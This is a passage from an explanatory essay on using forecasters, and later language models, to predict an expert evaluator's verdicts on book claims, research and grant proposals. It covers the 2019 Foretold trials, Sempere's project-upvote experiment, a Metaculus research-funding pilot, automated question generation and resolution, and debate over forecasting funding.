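Agreement can also come from shared bias. A commenter suggested that people close to effective altruism might be too quick to reject conventional wisdom on some topics. If Van Nostrand and the forecasters shared that tendency, the forecasters would predict her judgments well, and better than the crowdworkers could, without knowing more about the Industrial Revolution. The commenter expected this to explain only a small part of the result, but the trial collected no data on it. Gooen replied that he did not claim the method got much closer to the truth. He said that whole societies make correlated mistakes, and that in ancient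 Egypt it would have taken intense deliberation to see that the popular religion was false.

Using the same search engine can have the same effect. In the first pilot, Van Nostrand checked Harper's claim that nobody built ships larger than Rome's until the 15th century (she gave it as the 14th in her later *Epistemic Spot Check* of the same book). She and three of the forecasters searched for the claim online, and all four found what looked like confirmation. At the last moment she thought to check Chinese ships, which had overtaken Roman ones in size in the 13th century. She caught the mistake only because she already knew how far ahead of Europe China had been. She said that a procedure thorough enough to catch every such error would take far longer than a spot check.

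If she had not thought of China, she would have been wrong too, and forecasters who trusted the search results would have scored well. More forecasters would not have helped much if they had all run the same search. If this claim had not been randomly drawn for her to judge, a wrong forecast could have replaced her verdict, with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

Her verdicts in the main trial were also quick by her own standards, taking an average of 45 minutes per claim. She once spent 10 to 20 hours thoroughly checking a single paragraph of a published paper. Some of Landes's claims would take far longer to check. He held, for instance, that early modern Europe was more rational and less superstitious than other parts of the world. She thought that researching this properly would mean reading several books and checking those too, which would amount to a master's thesis.

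Even correct verdicts on single claims may not show whether a book is right, and forecasts of Van Nostrand's verdicts have the same limitation. Harper's and Ward-Perkins's books on Rome both did almost flawlessly in her spot checks, yet they give very different reasons for the empire's fall. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and 6 times in Ward-Perkins's. Van Nostrand wrote in *Epistemic Spot Check* that her method caught obvious flaws well enough, but focused too much on whether to trust a book and too little on understanding the subject.

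Lagerros and Gooen hoped to learn more from forecasters by asking them both what Van Nostrand would conclude and what they believed themselves. Someone who predicts her accurately but still disagrees with her seems to understand her reasoning and may know something she doesn't. A commenter objected that such a person may be attached to a belief for other reasons, such as loyalty to a group. Gooen agreed that accurate prediction was only minor evidence that someone was worth listening to. The trial collected less evidence than this, because it rewarded forecasters only for predicting Van Nostrand's conclusions.

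### Is this amplification, or just hiring researchers?

Another commenter questioned whether the scheme should be called amplification. The commenter argued that a researcher with 100 questions could hire ten people, give them ten questions each, and pay them according to how useful their work was, which is also "amplification" in a trivial sense. The forecasting scheme adds rules that limit what the employer can reward. She can't reward clear explanations, good work on questions she never judges, or an employee who tells her she is biased. She may not save time either, because reading and grading someone's research is usually much easier than redoing it to check their prediction.

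Gooen conceded that he wasn't sure what to call the method, and that employees could count as amplification. He thought the forecasting scheme had two advantages over ordinary hiring. Forecasters can see the current aggregate, so they can learn from one another and compete to improve it. Because everyone answers in the same format, an organiser can also measure each person's accuracy and gradually improve the system. Lagerros and Gooen compared receiving 100 predictions, which a computer can average instantly, with receiving 20 written reports, which someone has to read and decide how to weigh against each other.

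They also argued that the scheme could grow more easily than a staff of researchers. Scores let an organiser accept people without credentials, since nobody has to assess their work by hand. One participant in the discussion proposed reserving the word "amplification" for methods that are clearly more efficient and scale without much extra overhead, unlike a growing staff, which soon needs a personnel department. The trial did not meet this standard, because the forecasters supplied less information than Van Nostrand at a higher cost, and it did not test whether the scheme could scale.

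A different commenter pointed out that forecasters had sometimes spent longer on a claim than the original researcher had. One of the organisers replied that the value of what people would otherwise have done with their time mattered, as did the fact that her work could be outsourced at all. The commenter was still unsure whether the forecasters were any more replaceable than she was, and said that if they were all generalist researchers, having several of them do as much work as she did was not an obvious way to scale up. The organiser answered that forecasters had needed only some forecasting experience to be selected, and that some were much less experienced than others.

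Two forecasts supplied most of the gain, which strengthens the case for instead paying one or two able people to research the claims and write down what they think. The organisers did not try this, so nobody knows whether the forecasting rules added anything. They could reply that an employer first has to find those able people, and that scored forecasts are a way to do it.

Lagerros and Gooen also saw the method as a way for junior researchers to practise by predicting the conclusions of senior ones, and to show their skill without needing the right connections. Student groups, for example, might forecast the conclusions of reports by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. A commenter warned that someone who has learned to predict a researcher's views in one field may fail in another, where the researcher draws on different knowledge. Gooen expected good forecasters to notice when a field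 was unfamiliar and to widen their distributions. It would take many more than eight claims to tell whether a forecaster does this reliably or was lucky.

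## Using predicted judgments to evaluate research since 2020

In *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019), Lagerros and Gooen suggested that forecasters could help allocate grants, vet job applicants and review written work. They thought forecasters could be useful without matching the evaluator, since work of a tenth of the quality could still be worth buying at a hundredth of the cost. If there were hundreds of factual claims to check, for example, forecasters could settle the easy ones and show which of the others needed a senior researcher. A good forecasting record might also spare junior researchers some of the blog posts, networking and separate work trials they otherwise needed to prove themselves to employers in effective altruism.

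### The investor who misses the best company

Lagerros and Gooen's main warning was that the questions easiest to outsource may not be the ones that matter most. In their deliberately extreme example, an investor asks a crowd to predict which startups the investor will fund. The crowd always predicts "no investment" and is right 99 times in 100. But the one startup it gets wrong would have earned far more than the rest of the portfolio, so relying on the crowd would have been disastrous.

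An accuracy score can hide this problem. If the crowd gives every startup a 1% chance, its average log score is −0.08, much better than the −0.5 in the main trial, even though its forecasts don't distinguish between the startups. Random checks probably won't help either, because an investor who personally reviews 10 of the 100 has a 90% chance of missing the good one.

In the 2019 trial, Van Nostrand rated each claim's importance in advance, but the investor can't know beforehand which startup will matter. The crowd would be useful if it gave that startup a noticeably higher chance than the others, say 10%, prompting the investor to look more closely. A grantmaker who wants to try the method should therefore test whether forecasters put the best few applications near the top, as well as whether they are accurate on average.

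Important questions can also be hard to put into numbers. Lagerros and Gooen contrasted asking how much index funds would benefit future philanthropists, which people can estimate, with asking what new ideas could reliably improve the long-term future. Even questions that people can estimate need to be written clearly. A small team that forecasts its own questions can rely on shared context, but strangers need everything spelled out, as the pilot question about a "very high" burden of disease showed. Lagerros and Gooen expected writing clear questions to be expensive at scale.

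The value of a grant may not be clear for years. In 2022 one effective altruism researcher suggested asking forecasters to predict what a team of evaluators would say about a project five years after its grant. The researcher thought existing systems were not ready, partly because they lacked good categories for evaluating projects.

Gooen argued for keeping such later evaluations cheap. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, he imagined a judge who starts by reading everything the forecasters found. If they estimate a project's value at 60, and further research would move the judge to 40 or 80 with equal probability, the average verdict is still 60. The extra research makes the result less predictable without changing the forecasters' central estimate. Gooen concluded that the judge might need only to absorb the forecasters' information and check that their confidence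 was justified. This would save money but make it harder to catch shared mistakes, such as the error about Roman ships, which Van Nostrand spotted because she looked beyond the search results everyone had seen.

### A trial on small projects

Readers on LessWrong praised the 2019 trials when the site reviewed that year's posts. One called them the most serious attempt they knew of to amplify someone's reasoning in this way, though "only a baby step". Another liked the method but did not find the results very surprising. Eighty-eight people voted on 116 posts. In the ranking by the site's more established users, the post on the trials' results tied for 84th. The votes don't show whether people doubted the results or preferred other posts.

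The closest follow-up was a small experiment by Nuño Sempere, who had worked for Foretold as a contractor. *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects* (Sempere, 2020) cites the 2019 trials and describes his experiment as an example of Gooen's 2018 proposal. Sempere ran the experiment on Foretold, and Gooen was one of the ten forecasters.

Sempere cut a list of 75 project ideas to 20 and asked the forecasters to predict how many upvotes each would receive on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong. They made 135 predictions. He then carried out eight of the projects and published the results of five.

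| Project | Median forecast | Middle 50% of the forecast | Upvotes after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| More on Shapley values, a way to divide credit | 51 | 33–74 | 31 |
| How long past technology projects took | 46 | 28–68 | 49 |
| Review of two books on surveys | 35 | 19–59 | 27 |
| Accountability in international supply chains | 34 | 15–57 | 22 |
| How literature has influenced the world | 30 | 17–60 | 20 |

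The forecasts were too optimistic, but they ranked the projects correctly except for reversing the top two. Random guessing would do at least this well about 4% of the time. However, the technology project produced two posts, with 20 and 49 upvotes, and Sempere counted the 49. If he had counted the 20, the project would have tied for last place, and the forecasters' ranking would have looked much worse.

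Upvotes were also a poor measure of value. When Sempere rated 25 other posts himself, upvotes accounted for about 27% of the variation in his ratings. He published the supply-chain post on April Fools' Day, alongside other posts proposing new causes, and readers did not take it very seriously. Afterwards he thought it would have been better to forecast the scores of several trusted judges using a set of criteria. That would have been closer to the 2019 design.

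Sempere improved on the 2019 payment rule, which had discouraged people from sharing what they knew. He based half of each forecaster's pay on how much their own forecast improved on a fixed starting forecast, and half on how much the other forecasters improved on it. In the earlier example, posting a good argument cut the forecaster's expected gain from 0.12 to 0.01. Under Sempere's rule, it would raise the gain from 0.06 to 0.11. He also spent about $100 of the $259 in rewards on useful comments.

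One participant tried to manipulate the results by entering high forecasts for projects they wanted Sempere to carry out. This could have worked, because he planned to choose two projects by their forecasts, two at random and two by his own preference. Van Nostrand's forecasters had no such opportunity, because she drew her claims at random. If a grantmaker used forecasts to choose projects, applicants and their friends would have much more to gain from inflating them.

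Sempere had built the starting forecast from several points of view, including the upvotes on his earlier posts. That made it too high, and the forecasters did not correct it enough. The most accurate forecasts came from a deliberately pessimistic persona he called the Bent Cynic, which beat every participant. As in 2019, it is hard to tell how much the forecasters knew and how much they copied from the starting forecast.

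### What happened to Foretold

Sempere later worked for a few years as a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which Gooen had founded in 2019. QURI also tried to estimate the value of projects directly. One evaluator thought a set of evaluations had taken 10 to 30 hours, and that each estimate might eventually take 30 to 60 minutes. Someone else made rougher forecasts for about 150 project ideas in five hours, or about two minutes each. In the discussion, which linked to Gooen's 2018 proposal, one participant hoped that forecasters, and later machine learning, could extend a set of careful evaluations to many more documents.

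QURI did not reach that stage. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), Gooen announced that it would stop research and develop no new software. Foretold had not worked for some time, and QURI would formally close it. Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, partly because he was more worried about how soon powerful AI might arrive. He said that raising money had been difficult, and that two large funders had taken an interest in this kind of work but closed their programmes fairly quickly. These reasons for stopping are not evidence that the method failed.

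### Forecasting the value of research proposals

Science funders are also short of reviewers' time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress Forecasting* (2024) describes a pilot with the forecasting site Metaculus in autumn 2023. The pilot was inspired by a paper by Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan and has no apparent connection to the 2019 trials.

In Franzoni and Stephan's scheme, as the Federation of American Scientists explains it, reviewers estimate the probability that a proposal will achieve an outcome and rate the value of that outcome, for example from 0 to 100. Multiplying the two gives the outcome's expected value, and a proposal with several outcomes is scored by the sum of their expected values. A safe project with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 20 scores 18, and a risky one with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 80 scores 24. Reviewers who prefer projects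 that are likely to work would choose the safe one, and separating the two judgments is meant to limit the effect of that preference.

The pilot covered five life-science proposals for focused research organisations, non-profits that tackle well-defined technical problems that universities and companies are unlikely to solve. One proposed independent tests of commercial antibodies, because many do not work as advertised. Each proposal had two milestones, and reviewers made three forecasts per milestone, which matches the 30 questions in Metaculus' *FRO Casting*. The forecasters included the Metaculus community and three of its professional forecasters, and 25 subject experts were also due to take part, according to *Metaculus announces forecasting tournament*.

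The pilot's proposals lacked details about methods, experimental protocols and the applicants' earlier work, so reviewers found it hard to judge whether the projects were technically feasible. Van Nostrand's forecasters could read the book and look up the history, but reviewers can't look up an experimental plan that the applicants haven't written down. A funder can fix this by asking for longer proposals, but that means more work for every applicant, including those who aren't funded.

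Unlike the 2019 trials, the pilot asked people to predict whether projects would reach milestones, which is usually a matter of fact. A funder who wants to score forecasts of a project's value still has to find someone to judge that value.

### Language models as question writers and judges

Language models have since made it much easier to write and settle questions, at least when the answers are public facts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) set out to create large sets of questions for testing AI forecasters. Their project appears to have had no connection with the 2019 trials. They gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts, and the agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then removed duplicates and questions that were unclear, uninteresting or hard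 to check, leaving 1,499.

Outside experts reviewed 149 of these questions and rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A separate expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found three that had no valid answer under the questions' rules. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimated a failure rate of about 4%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 8%. The historical rate on Metaculus is about 8%.

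The system settled the questions using three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. It made four mistakes on the 100 questions the expert checked. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI, so doing all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

These savings would not carry over fully to a trial like the one in 2019. Bosse and colleagues' questions concern events such as court rulings and elections, which a model can look up. Van Nostrand had to weigh incomplete evidence about the 18th century, and readers cared about her verdict because they trusted her. Gemini also tended to accept search snippets without checking whether they came from a source the question allowed, which would matter in that kind of work. Three copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake.

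Bosse and colleagues also had models forecast the answers and graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved "yes", and all three models beat the 0.21 they would have scored by giving every question that probability. In a separate test, splitting questions into subquestions improved the score modestly, from 0.141 to 0.132. Christiano's amplification loop includes this step, but the 2019 trials left it out.

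### Models that predict a judge

In 2018 Gooen expected people's predictions to become training data for machines that would eventually take over the predicting. Bosse and colleagues instead gave general-purpose models some web research and asked for a probability, without needing a crowd to forecast similar questions first. An organiser could now have a model predict every item in a batch from the start and spend the whole human budget on the evaluator. However, accuracy on public events doesn't show that this would work, because predicting a particular person's verdict also requires knowing how that person weighs evidence.

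The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, has a plan that comes closer to testing this. Its *Grant Proposal* would compare language models' ratings of research with those of human evaluators, including what each focuses on. The first stage would use existing models, and the second would train models a little on past human evaluations. This resembles Gooen's expectation, except that the models would learn from the judges' own evaluations rather than from people's predictions of them. The early results are only illustrative, so they can't yet show how well a model could substitute for a reviewer. There is no sign that the plan came out of the 2019 trials.

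FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, has applied forecasting to funding decisions more directly. In 2026 it took 18 AI safety proposals seeking between $50,000 and $2.9 million and forecast the outcome of each if a donor gave nothing, the full remaining amount, or something in between. The difference between these forecasts is an estimate of what the donation would achieve, allowing for the chance that other funders would step in.

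This is closer to what a donor needs than a single quality score, but harder to check. A donor can give each proposal only one amount, so the forecasts for the other two will never be tested. FutureSearch also predicted outcomes directly, without a trusted evaluator, and there is no evidence that it took the design from Lagerros and Gooen.

### The argument over funding

In 2026 people in effective altruism argued over whether forecasting deserved its funding. Much of the debate was about predictions of AI's future, but parts of it also apply to predicted judgments. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI might soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. If the forecasts in the main 2019 trial had cost a hundredth as much and been just as informative, their benefit-cost ratio would have risen from about 0.7 to about 70. That would settle the objection that forecasters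 cost more than Van Nostrand, although the organisers would still have to pay her and spend time running the trial.

He also said that forecasts were most useful alongside detailed research that explained the main arguments, and that such research often did not exist. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace an evaluator's written reasoning with a number. Van Nostrand's readers could follow her evidence and disagree with her, but they can't examine the reasoning behind an average of 19 distributions unless the forecasters also write it down.

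A critic replied that funders needed evidence that forecasts had improved decisions, not just informed them. The institute said that much of its evidence was confidential. The 2019 trials don't provide this evidence, since they measured accuracy and cost but not whether anyone made a better decision.

Another participant asked whose job it was to find questions that would benefit from forecasts, and how much time the leaders of organisations outside AI spent looking for them. Forecasting might be of little use to these leaders if they had looked hard and found none, but there might be easy gains if they had never looked. Language models can draft thousands of questions from the news, but a grantmaker still has to know which answers would change a grant.
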